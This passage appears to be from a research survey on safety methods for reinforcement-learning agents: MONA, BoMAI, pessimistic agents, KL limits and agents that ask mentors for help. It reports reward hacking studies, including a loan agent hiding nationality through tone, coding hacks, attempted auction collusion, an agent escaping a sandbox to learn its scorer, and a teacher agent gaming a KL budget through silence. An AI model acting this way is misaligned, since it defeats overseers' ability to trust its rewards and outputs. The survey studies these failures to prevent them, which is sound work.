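The main version of this experiment calculated the best action for every position without a neural network, but the team also trained a network on the task with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the team's released data, without retraining the agents. With ordinary training, the network hacked its reward in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it never hacked its reward and behaved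 as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases.

The approval in this task came from a policy that already solved it as intended, so the overseer knew what the agent should do. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do well. Even when the errors were large, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. But they could choose that horizon because they knew what the hack looked like. A developer who didn't know this would not know which horizon was too long.

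The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed them to make multi-step hacks possible. In the coding task, they told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They also built an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the researchers could not use this environment to test whether MONA helps. The published results show that MONA can prevent these hacks when ordinary training produces them, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

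### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on later outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the overseer judged each rewritten application by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision on it. The agent received no credit for its own later step, but it soon learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The hack needed only a later decision-maker that the agent could influence and a reward that depended on the result.

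Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task in the agent's place. This prevents the agent from using any plan that the overseer could not carry out. A less restrictive overseer can judge whether the action looks useful for an agent that will continue the task. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer waits until the task is finished and rewards the action for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

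Consulting a better predictor does not remove the problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan task asks a prediction market how well each rewritten application will do. Traders may notice the hidden clue about nationality and bet on a high score without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then unknowingly approve a hack, even though nobody had observed an outcome.

In the camera task, Heath tried computing approval from two trained classifiers. One predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other whether it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between their outputs. In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and mostly failed to do anything useful.

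That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original networks had about a million. The agent may not have had time to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needs examples already labelled as hacks, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognise. Heath presents the work as a pilot and argues that the main difficulty now is building learned approval that is useful without rewarding hacking again.

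### The cost in performance

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. The agent then picks each action as if the expert will take over afterwards, and doing this at every step earns at least as much as following the expert throughout. With approval from a perfect expert, MONA finds the best possible policy. BoMAI's performance theorem also guarantees performance at least as good as a human mentor's. It doesn't require anyone to estimate future reward, but it holds only in the limit.

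MONA should usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not try to maximise the total. In the coding and loan tasks, the reward it gave up would have come from hacks. In other tasks, it could also give up reward from good ideas that the overseer does not understand. The paper's example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts first took for a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would have disapproved, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

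The team therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems, but that more capable ones might need MONA.

### MONA and BoMAI compared

| | BoMAI | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Every step until the end of the episode | One step of a longer task, or a few |
| Box | A sealed room that stays shut until the episode ends | No box, but the overseer must not use the outcomes of the agent's actions |
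| Source of foresight | Its own planning within the episode, and the operator's judgment about anything later | The overseer's approval |
| Guarantee | Its world-model probably becomes benign in the end, if the assumptions hold | Training gives no incentive to influence later rewards, but the network may still do so |

BoMAI can receive the same kind of non-myopic approval as MONA if its operator scores a research proposal by how promising it seems. BoMAI uses walls to keep the proposal's real consequences from affecting the score, while MONA uses a rule about what the overseer may look at. The loan experiment with the frozen copy shows what happens when that rule fails, which undermines MONA much as a leak in the room would undermine BoMAI.

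The designs also share a weakness. An agent can earn more by giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and MONA does not stop a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. BoMAI has a further problem, which MONA reduces. BoMAI plans over the whole episode, so it could spend the first nine steps winning the operator's trust and then exploit that trust in the tenth.

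MONA's guarantee concerns incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly would let the agent score higher. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward in the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing MONA's objective has an incentive to control only the current situation, reward and approval. The proof relies on a causal diagram in which no path leads from later events to what the agent maximises. But Cohen and colleagues have already shown with their memory-cell model that a diagram like this does not settle how an agent will behave.

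Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A network may have acquired other aims before MONA training begins, or it may take the first step of a hack by accident because that step also earns immediate reward. The relation between horizon and reward is irregular. In a small decision problem they describe, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than planned ones, which seems right because an elaborate scheme is unlikely to arise by accident.

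If an agent counts rewards over the next few steps when choosing each action, rewards beyond those steps can still affect its choice. The choice depends on what the agent will do at those steps, which depends on rewards further ahead. BoMAI avoids this because every action in an episode counts rewards only up to the end of that episode.

An agent that is indifferent to the outside world can still produce harmful output. *How BoMAI Might fail*, a forum post, shares Wei Dai's worry about ideas that the operator carries out of the room, and gives the example of a very convincing argument that people should do whatever AI systems want.

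### Agents without a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues want the computer in BoMAI's sealed room to have no outside connection and to run an operating system mathematically proved to work as specified. Most of today's AI agents are useful because they lack this isolation. They search the web, run programs and use other people's services during a task, so their actions affect the outside world while they are still earning reward.

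Developers often rely on a software sandbox to restrict what an agent can reach. Suppose an agent taking a test finds a flaw in its sandbox, and a computer outside holds information about how the test's scorer works. If the agent can fetch that information before the episode ends, its actions outside the sandbox affect its reward for that episode.

The assumption that the box is sealed would then be false. As with a leak in BoMAI's room, even the most accurate world-model would not be benign, and a penalty on memory could not make it benign.

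Myopia would not remove the need for a secure sandbox either. An agent that cares only about its score in the current episode still has a reason to learn how the scorer works, and to leave the sandbox if that information is outside it.

For a neural network, the seal also has to last beyond the end of the episode, because the training program usually stores rewards and uses them afterwards to adjust the network's weights. If something outside altered the stored rewards before the update, training would reinforce whatever actions had led to the alteration. The number in memory actually shapes the network, whereas in BoMAI the memory-cell model was only a hypothesis that the agent might adopt.

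This matters for MONA too, because Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer take a long time over an approval and even commission a research project. The agent's action could have real effects in the meantime. Unless the overseer is shielded from those effects, the approval may end up depending on them.

### The missing neural version of BoMAI

Nobody appears to have published a neural-network version of BoMAI that includes its memory penalty. MONA keeps the short horizon, but its networks choose actions directly and have no separate world-model to which a penalty could apply.

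An engineer could start with an agent that does learn a world-model. The engineer could imitate BoMAI's two memory tapes by giving the model a small memory for predicting rewards during an episode and a much larger one for updating its picture of the world between episodes. But BoMAI weighs complete models against each other, and its memory penalty lets a benign model outrank a harmful one that predicts equally well. Gradient descent produces a single network, which might mix benign and harmful ways of predicting, and limiting its memory could make it less accurate without making it benign.

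Researchers could still test the idea by building a simulated room in which the operator's score and the stored score always agree during training, then letting the agent cause the stored score to change after the door opens. If agents with less memory were less likely to do this while performing the task equally well, that would be more direct evidence for the penalty than the leaderboard comparison Cohen and colleagues used.

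## Does pessimism work when beliefs are approximate?

Pessimism reduces accidents in neural-network agents, but mainly the kinds that the agents have already experienced or their designers expected. Under Cohen and Hutter's much broader precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes a simple unprecedented event on its own, whether or not its designers thought of that event. The proof needs exact posterior weights on very improbable models, and every system built so far replaces these weights with something cruder.

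### A pessimistic agent on a grid

The most direct attempt to build Cohen and Hutter's agent was a 2021 project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out safety research. Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke worked on it with Cohen as their adviser. As they explain in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the original agent is intractable except in very simple environments, so they replaced its world-models with Q-values, which estimate how much future reward an action will bring.

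Their agent keeps a distribution of possible Q-values for each action and judges the action by a low quantile of that distribution. Suppose it gives a shortcut a 3 per cent chance of being worth nothing and a 97 per cent chance of being worth at least 0.8. The 1 per cent quantile is then 0, while the 5 per cent quantile is at least 0.8. The choice of quantile controls how pessimistic the agent is, as β does in the original agent.

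The team tested this on a small grid with random rewards, unreliable movement and cliffs around the edge. An agent that fell off a cliff got zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but never went over the edge. The agent eventually earned more than the mentor and stopped asking for help, and it never fell.

A grid suits this method because a table can hold a separate entry for every action on every square. An untried step over the cliff stays uncertain however much the agent learns elsewhere. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so training it on safe steps also changes its estimate for the step over the cliff, and may leave little uncertainty about that step even though the agent has never tried it.

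The team planned to move on to cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and to estimate the quantiles with a neural network. The project's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents* by j-bernardi, lists the table version as done and the deep version as work in progress. It lists a version based on the deep Q-network and a faithful version of the Bayesian agent as on hold. Nobody appears to have published a finished deep version.

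### Penalties for disagreement

Mainstream deep learning researchers adopted pessimism for a different reason. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. If ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average.

The problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot check its estimates by trying actions. The agent also bases each value estimate on its estimate for the next step, so small errors can compound until the estimates grow without limit.

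Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues (2021), in *PEBL*, train an ensemble of networks and score an action $a$ in situation $s$ by

$$\mu(s,a)-\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the networks' estimates and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. They use this score both to choose actions and to calculate the training targets, so disagreement about a later step also lowers the value of the steps that lead to it. They also give each network its own random function as a starting point, to make the networks differ where there are no data. On standard benchmarks, they report, the method often beat the best existing ones.

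Two earlier methods, MOPO and MOReL, are more like Cohen and Hutter's agent because they learn world-models. As Smit and colleagues describe them, both measure how much the world-models in an ensemble disagree, subtract that amount from the predicted reward, and train a policy in the resulting pessimistic world.

Some evidence that this kind of pessimism helps comes from small problems where researchers can estimate uncertainty properly. In a 2020 comparison by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, as described by Smit and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning did well on a huge set of random data but quickly got worse on data from experts. Copying the behaviour in the data could do no better than whoever produced it, and methods that stayed close to that behaviour improved on it only slightly. Penalising uncertainty was the most robust method across different kinds of data.

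### A car that avoids crashes while it learns

An agent that learns in the real world has to avoid failures during training as well as afterwards. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive fast over rough ground. Their method has an actor, a network that chooses actions, and an ensemble of critics, which are networks that predict the reward to come. Each critic gives a whole distribution of possible totals, $Z$, and the actor learns to maximise the average of the worst outcomes:

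$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Z\mid Z\text{ is in its worst fraction }\alpha\,].$$

Combining the critics' distributions before taking the worst part penalizes actions that the critics disagree about. If one critic is certain that an action is worth 1 and another is certain that it is worth 0, taking the worst half of each distribution separately gives averages of 1 and 0, and the mean of those is 0.5. The worst half of the combined distribution averages 0.

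The car also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only when the critics are confident that actions near the limit are safe. In one version, Stachowicz and Levine train the critics to be uncertain about actions beyond the limit. This trained uncertainty substitutes for the probability that a Bayesian prior keeps on disaster, but it only covers speed, which the engineers chose because they already knew that slow driving was usually safe.

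RACER let the car reach speeds more than 10 per cent higher by the end of training, and it cut failures during training by more than half. It almost eliminated failures at high speed. This is good evidence that pessimism can help an agent learn, since crashes interrupt training. But the car still crashed, and it could learn from its crashes only because someone put it back on its wheels. Stachowicz and Levine say a true safety guarantee in such settings would require a very conservative policy.

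The table applies each rule to the delivery robot from the earlier example, assuming the robot knows the exact posterior. The usual road is worth 0.5, so the robot takes the shortcut if the shortcut scores above 0.5. In the last column, nearly all of the disaster model's weight has moved to the leading model.

| Rule | Shortcut's score if the disaster model has a weight of 0.03 | Score if its weight is one in a million |
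|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 1 per cent quantile | 0 | 0.80 |
| Worst case at β = 0.98 | 0 | 0.80 |

Subtracting one standard deviation doesn't stop the robot even when the disaster has a weight of 3 per cent. The last three rules do stop it, and with a more extreme setting, such as a quantile of one in ten million, they would also stop it when the disaster is rarer. With an ensemble of five networks, no setting will stop the robot if none of the five predicts the disaster.

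### When caution becomes a setting to tune

Many deep reinforcement learning methods train two critics and use the lower of their estimates to improve accuracy. The right amount of pessimism for this purpose depends on the task. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) compared an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same agent on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Averaged over ten runs, the optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic version did better on Hopper. Too much pessimism can keep an agent from trying actions that would have earned more reward.

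Their solution adjusts the level of pessimism during training, favouring levels that have recently improved the agent's reward. This outperformed methods with a fixed level, but it would be a poor way to set β, because past reward doesn't reflect disasters that have never happened and so gives no reason to stay cautious about them.

Caution doesn't always reduce performance. Safety critics are networks that predict harm, and they often make an agent too cautious. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that varies its caution according to how uncertain the critic is. It reduced safety violations by about 40 per cent while earning similar or higher reward. This is useful where violations are common and tolerable, but the precedent theorem is about preventing the first violation.

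Developers can apply the same rules to language models by training several reward models, networks that predict how people would rate an answer. Suppose three reward models score one answer at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and another at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. A pessimistic developer would choose the second answer because its minimum score is higher, even though its average is lower. The developer can use the minimum as the reward in training, or generate several answers and release the one with the highest minimum. Neither approach helps if all the reward models make the same mistake.

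### Staying close to an imitator

Another safeguard for language models keeps the trained model close to a base policy. This is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to predict text. Training limits or penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{base})=\sum_{x}\text{agent}(x)\,\ln\frac{\text{agent}(x)}{\text{base}(x)},$$

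where $x$ ranges over possible outputs. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the agent always does something that the base policy does with probability $p$, the cost is $\ln(1/p)$. A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent do, every time, something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 times. Anything the base policy never does has an infinite cost.

That last property makes the rule attractive if the base policy is a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rule can fail if the base policy is only an imitation of that person, even an ideal Bayesian one. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitator has seen too little to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 per cent. By the usual measure of imitation, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$, the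 imitator's error is only 0.01 nats. An agent that always takes the action is infinitely far from the person but only 4.6 nats from the imitator, so a budget of 10 nats would allow it.

The imitator is right to be unsure, because a careful predictor should not rule out behaviour in situations it has never seen. An agent that maximises reward can search for whatever the imitator has failed to rule out. Cohen and colleagues prove that the search can succeed after any simple event $E$ that has never happened before. If $U$ is the agent's objective, $\xi$ is the Bayesian mixture, $h$ is the history up to $E$, and $v$ is any target below the highest value the agent could achieve according to $\xi$, then some policy exceeds $v$ while satisfying, in bits,

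$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\xi)\ <\ K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for a search and a few conditional statements.

The proof pairs each model of the person with a second model. The second model predicts the same behaviour until $E$ happens, and then predicts that the person will follow a near-optimal policy, one that achieves more than $v$. If its program is 20 bits longer, its prior weight is about a millionth of the original's. Both models fit the data from before $E$ equally well, so more of that data doesn't change the ratio. When $E$ happens, the imitator still gives the near-optimal policy a probability of about one in a million, so the agent's penalty for following it is at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

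The precedent theorem uses the same kind of construction to protect people. The agent in that theorem can never rule out that $E$ leads to disaster, so it leaves $E$ to the mentor. In this case, the imitator can never rule out that $E$ turns the person into a reward maximiser, and the agent exploits that uncertainty.

More training data barely helps. Seeing more of the person's behaviour affects the bound only because the simplest new events gradually run out. They run out extremely slowly, because even reaching a round-numbered step, such as the billionth, is a simple event that has never happened before. The agent can imitate the base policy until then and save its whole budget.

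A working planner would need far more than 20 extra bits. If it needed 1,000 bits in total, the divergence would be about 693 nats, much more than developers would want to allow in one conversation. But the theorem concerns the agent's whole lifetime. An agent allowed to diverge by an average of 0.01 nats per token (the small piece of text a language model produces at each step) can diverge by 10,000 nats over a million tokens. The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can stay within such a limit. Whether reinforcement learning would find that policy depends on how capable the agent is and whether near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues assume.

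They also considered limiting the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. This would be worse because, even with a perfect imitation of the person, a limit of 0.01 would let the agent put an extra 1 per cent of probability on the plan with the highest reward, whatever that plan was.

### The teacher that said nothing

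Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this failure in a real language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while Mixtral, an openly available model, wrote the student's side. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received this score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the base policy. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

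With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Silence increases the total reward because silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit into the conversation. For example, if a conversation has room for 250 tokens, five ordinary exchanges of 50 tokens that earn 0.9 each would total 4.5, while 25 silent exchanges of ten tokens would total 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more exchanges.

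Silence was unlikely at first, so the agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, because it tends to continue a simple pattern, and each further empty turn used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could not force silence every time but still used most of the budget trying.

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the budgets the same. The share of empty turns stayed about the same under the smaller budget and rose under the larger one. The average divergence per token had halved, so by that measure the agent's behaviour looked more normal. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

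GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations. It rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7 per cent of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7 per cent of the time. It also rated the untrained model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent 96 per cent of the time.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern and then stay there with little further divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers would repeatedly answer a sad student with silence in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, which would put the agent further from real people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also did not test whether a policy becomes easier to reach because it maximises reward, and silence is a simple pattern for other reasons.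 They discarded one of their seven agents because it had not learned to earn enough reward. Mixtral is now an old model, and the experiment involved no unprecedented event or danger to anyone.

### A pessimistic base policy

They propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the querying imitator. As long as the true model of the person is among its leading models, the querying imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person.

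For example, if one leading model gives an action a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3, the imitator uses 0.3. Always taking that action then gives a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the imitator. If the first model is correct, the divergence from the real person is only 0.5 nats, so the limit is stricter than it needs to be. If any leading model gives the action a probability of zero, the agent can't take it.

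Sometimes no policy fits within the budget, and the agent has to ask a person what to do. Cohen and colleagues also accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour may prevent some of the benefits of superhuman ability. One reader of a forum post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations can probably also extrapolate what normal behaviour would look like there. The first reader thought reward would extrapolate further, since a person might reward a cure for malaria without being able to recognise the steps that led to it.

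Nobody has tested the remedy, because nobody knows how to compute it at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a first step, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that its networks cover every relevant possibility. Small ensembles cannot be expected to do this.

### An adversary that looks for the worst case

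An ensemble contains a disaster model only by luck. Cohen's alternative is to search for one deliberately. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, he develops the idea he had sketched in the earlier discussion of his and Hutter's agent. The agent acts in the world and collects data. A second network, the adversary, learns a world-model that has to fit those data almost as well as the best model does. Within that limit, training pushes it to predict low rewards for the agent. The agent then practises in the adversary's world and learns to act well there:

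$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ V^{\pi}_{\nu}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{loss}(\nu)\le \mathrm{loss}_{\text{best}}+m.$$

The margin $m$ sets the level of pessimism. If the loss is the total log-loss on all the data plus a complexity penalty that matches the prior, the adversary may use any model whose posterior weight is at least $e^{-m}$ times that of the best model. The delivery robot's disaster model has a thirtieth of the leading model's weight, so a margin of about 3.4 nats is enough to include it. A disaster model with a weight of one in a million would need a margin of about 13.7 nats. The margin has to apply to the total loss, because an allowance of 0.001 nats per observation would grow to 1,000 nats after a million observations. The adversary could then use models that contradict much of what the agent had learned.

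Cohen uses this design to argue that an agent would not lie. Developers give it training data in which lying always leads to the lowest possible reward. The most likely explanation might be that lies get punished only when people can recognise them. But a world where every lie gets punished also fits the data, so the adversary can choose that one. When the agent practises there, it can try subtle lies that no person has had to deal with, and it gets the lowest reward for them too. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback, where the adversary can choose a world where even successful tampering gets punished.

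Cohen applies the idea to the problem of training a reporter to reveal an AI system's knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. In their example, people label videos according to whether a diamond is still in its vault. A reporter can fit the labels by reporting the system's knowledge or by reporting what a person watching the video would believe, but the second kind misses a theft that fools the viewer. He suggests training many reporters that fit the labels and treating the diamond as gone if any of them reports it missing. This works if at least one of them reports the theft and the others do not constantly raise false alarms.

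Each of these arguments depends on how well the search works. The adversary must be able to represent a world where every lie gets punished, including lies that look nothing like the examples, and gradient descent must find that world. If training stops at a world where some lies go unpunished, the agent will behave well in practice sessions but may still lie outside them. Cohen offers a template for a safety argument but reports no experiment.

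### Whether a very pessimistic agent can act

Strong pessimism might leave an agent unable to do anything, because the adversary could find a plausible way for every action to end badly. Cohen accepts that this can happen, but argues that training data limit which worlds the adversary can propose. Once a mentor has shown that an action is fine, any world in which it is always disastrous no longer fits the data. He also cites his proof with Hutter that a pessimistic agent with a mentor eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

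The reply shows that pessimism and competence are compatible in principle, but one demonstration rules out fewer objections than it seems to. If a mentor crosses a bridge safely on Monday, the adversary can no longer claim that crossing it is always fatal, but it can still claim that crossing it on Tuesday is. About a million such conditions can be written in 20 bits, and an adversary with a margin of 20 bits (13.9 nats) could use nearly any of them that hasn't yet come true. The agent can still get things done by handing each doubtful choice to its mentor, so the burden of pessimism depends on how much of the mentor's time this takes. Cohen and Hutter's proof shows that the probability of deferring goes to zero, but not how quickly.

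Cohen has two ideas for reducing this problem. One is to make the harmful explanations more complex, so that a smaller margin is enough to exclude the absurd ones. The other is to make the agent pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether it is lying, and have it weigh everything else by its ordinary probability. In his example, the agent could then treat the worry that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays like any other possibility.

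The second idea is probably easier to build, since engineers can collect examples of truths and lies and train a cautious judge on them. But somebody has to choose the questions, whereas the precedent theorem was valuable because it also covers events nobody has thought to ask about.

Cohen adds that an agent that is too pessimistic would fail gracefully instead of catastrophically. This is true of an assistant that declines to answer, but less true of a car that stops in a fast lane, where doing nothing is also dangerous and a mentor may not be able to take over in time.

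## Do deep agents ask for help before they make a mistake?

A mentor can prevent an irreversible mistake only if the agent asks in time. In experiments, neural-network agents often ask too late or not at all, sometimes because the network never learned to represent what makes the situation new. Theoretical work from 2024 and 2025 shows that an agent could ask in time and still need its mentor less and less, but it assumes that the agent can tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

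### Asking when uncertain

Most agents of this kind use some version of uncertainty-triggered deferral. At each step:

1. The agent estimates how uncertain it is about what to do.
2. It compares this estimate with a threshold.
3. If the estimate is above the threshold, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent does.
4. The agent learns from the mentor's action, so that it needs less help in similar situations.
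5. If the agent has a query budget, it deducts the request and stops asking once the budget runs out.

Suppose an agent asks for help when the variance of its five networks' estimates exceeds 1. If the networks estimate the value of an action as 1, 7, 3, 6 and 3, the mean is 4 and the variance is 4.8, so the agent asks for help. If they estimate the value of another action as 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8, the mean is again 4 but the variance is only 0.02, so the agent acts. It would act even if the true value were −100, because the variance only measures how much the networks disagree.

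The effect of a threshold of 1 also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the second variance would be 2 and the agent would ask. To avoid this, designers can record the agent's uncertainty during training and set the threshold at, for example, the level that the uncertainty exceeded a tenth of the time. An agent with a budget of questions may use them up before it meets any real danger, because an untrained agent is uncertain about nearly everything.

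An early version of this idea came from imitation learning. DAgger, a standard method, trains a novice on data from both its own behaviour and an expert's, but does not account for safety. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) used disagreement among several networks to decide when the novice could safely act. They reported that the novice was safer and learned faster than with other versions of DAgger on two simulated control tasks.

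*CubeDAgger* (2025) writes the earlier method's rule as a formula in which the novice acts only if its networks agree closely with one another and their average action is close to the expert's. If the expert would steer a car 10 degrees left and all five networks would steer it 30 degrees right, the second condition stops the novice even though the networks agree. But the rule can detect this shared mistake only because the expert supplies an action at every step, so it saves none of the expert's time.

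Later methods were designed to ask for help less often. In 2020, Da Silva and colleagues introduced uncertainty-aware action advising for deep reinforcement learning. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) added a budget for requests and used risk as well as novelty to decide when to ask. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sahir and Das had the agent learn a model of its teacher so that it could reuse earlier advice. The agent asked only when both it and this model were uncertain, which sometimes improved learning in Atari games. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides such methods into those that ask when the agent is uncertain and those that ask when the situation is new.

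### The misplaced coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied when an agent asks for help in the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a level, earning 10 points if it reaches a coin and nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. During training the coin was always at the far right, but in the test it could be anywhere.

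In training, an agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand wall does as well as one whose goal is to get the coin. In the test, the trained agent would jump over a coin in the middle of the level and keep running to the right. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

The mentor was a second network that the researchers had trained with the coin in random places. Each time the agent asked for help, the mentor chose one action. The researchers tested seven triggers on 1,000 levels and compared them with asking at random.

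| Trigger | When the agent asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five measures of confidence in its action | When confidence is low | Better than no help, but worse than asking at random |
| Anomaly detector on the screen image | When the image looks unlike those in training | Barely better than the confidence measures |
| Anomaly detector on the agent's internal representation | When the representation looks unlike those in training | About as good as asking at random |
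| Random | With a fixed probability at each step | As good as or better than every other trigger |

With the confidence measures, the agent most often asked for help at the far right wall, where the coin used to be. By then it had already passed the real coin, where it had rarely asked for help. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it asked at the wall because the level had not ended as expected.

They set each threshold so that the agent would have asked for help on a certain percentage of steps in the training levels. In the test levels, it asked on almost exactly the same percentage. So moving the coin hardly changed how often the agent was unsure, even though it had made the agent's goal wrong.

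They suspect that asking at random did well because it brought help early. If the coin is 50 steps into a level and the agent asks on a random 10 per cent of steps, the mentor chooses about five actions before the agent reaches the coin. An agent that waits until the far wall to ask has had no help by then.

To find out how well any trigger could do, they trained two more networks directly on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. Both did far better than the other methods, and better than the mentor playing alone. One network received the screen as input and called the mentor on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal representation and called the mentor on 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it was not. It had learned to call the mentor near ledges, where many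 of the coins were.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably leaves out the coin. The agent could earn every reward in training by running right, so it didn't need to represent the coin. If so, a trigger based on that representation cannot react to a misplaced coin, whatever its threshold. Training five such networks might not help either, because all five could leave out the coin.

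Every trigger still did better than no help. But an agent that has run past the coin in CoinRun may still be able to go back for it, whereas asking for help after an irreversible mistake would be useless.

### Nineteen environments

Some of the same researchers then tested the idea more widely in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025). Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, is named after the task of learning to "yield and request control". It has 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trains alone on one set of tasks, then faces unfamiliar ones with an expert available, which is either a trained network or a hand-written program.

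For each step that the expert controls, the agent loses a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 0.1 per step and α is 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 for each step of help. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about nothing. The researchers score each method over a range of values for α because the price of an expert's time varies between applications.

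The agent never meets the expert in training, so its designers need some other way to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues simulated the pairing on the training tasks, using a deliberately under-trained copy as the agent and the fully trained agent as the expert. They kept the threshold that worked best in this simulation. Methods that chose their threshold this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

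No method did well in every environment. Even the most successful of the 23 came first in only three, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated triggers in several. As in the CoinRun study, the researchers also trained networks directly on the test tasks. Replacing a method's simple threshold rule with such a network improved performance substantially in 10 environments, while replacing the rehearsal with a perfect evaluation usually made little difference. The main weakness was therefore the kind of rule rather than the choice of threshold.

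These networks did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observations than when they received only the agent's internal features or outputs. This agrees with the CoinRun result. An agent trained only to work alone does not seem to develop a readily usable signal of when it needs help.

The scores combine reward with a penalty for using help, so they do not directly show whether requests came in time. LavaGap is more informative, because an agent that falls into the lava cannot recover. Two triggers came close to the best achievable score there, so they must often have brought help before a fatal step. However, the agent had already encountered lava in training, on a smaller grid. Climber, a video game, is better evidence that a trigger can recognise something new. In it, the agent handled difficult obstacles it had seen before and left unfamiliar gaps to the expert.

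### Language models that can ask

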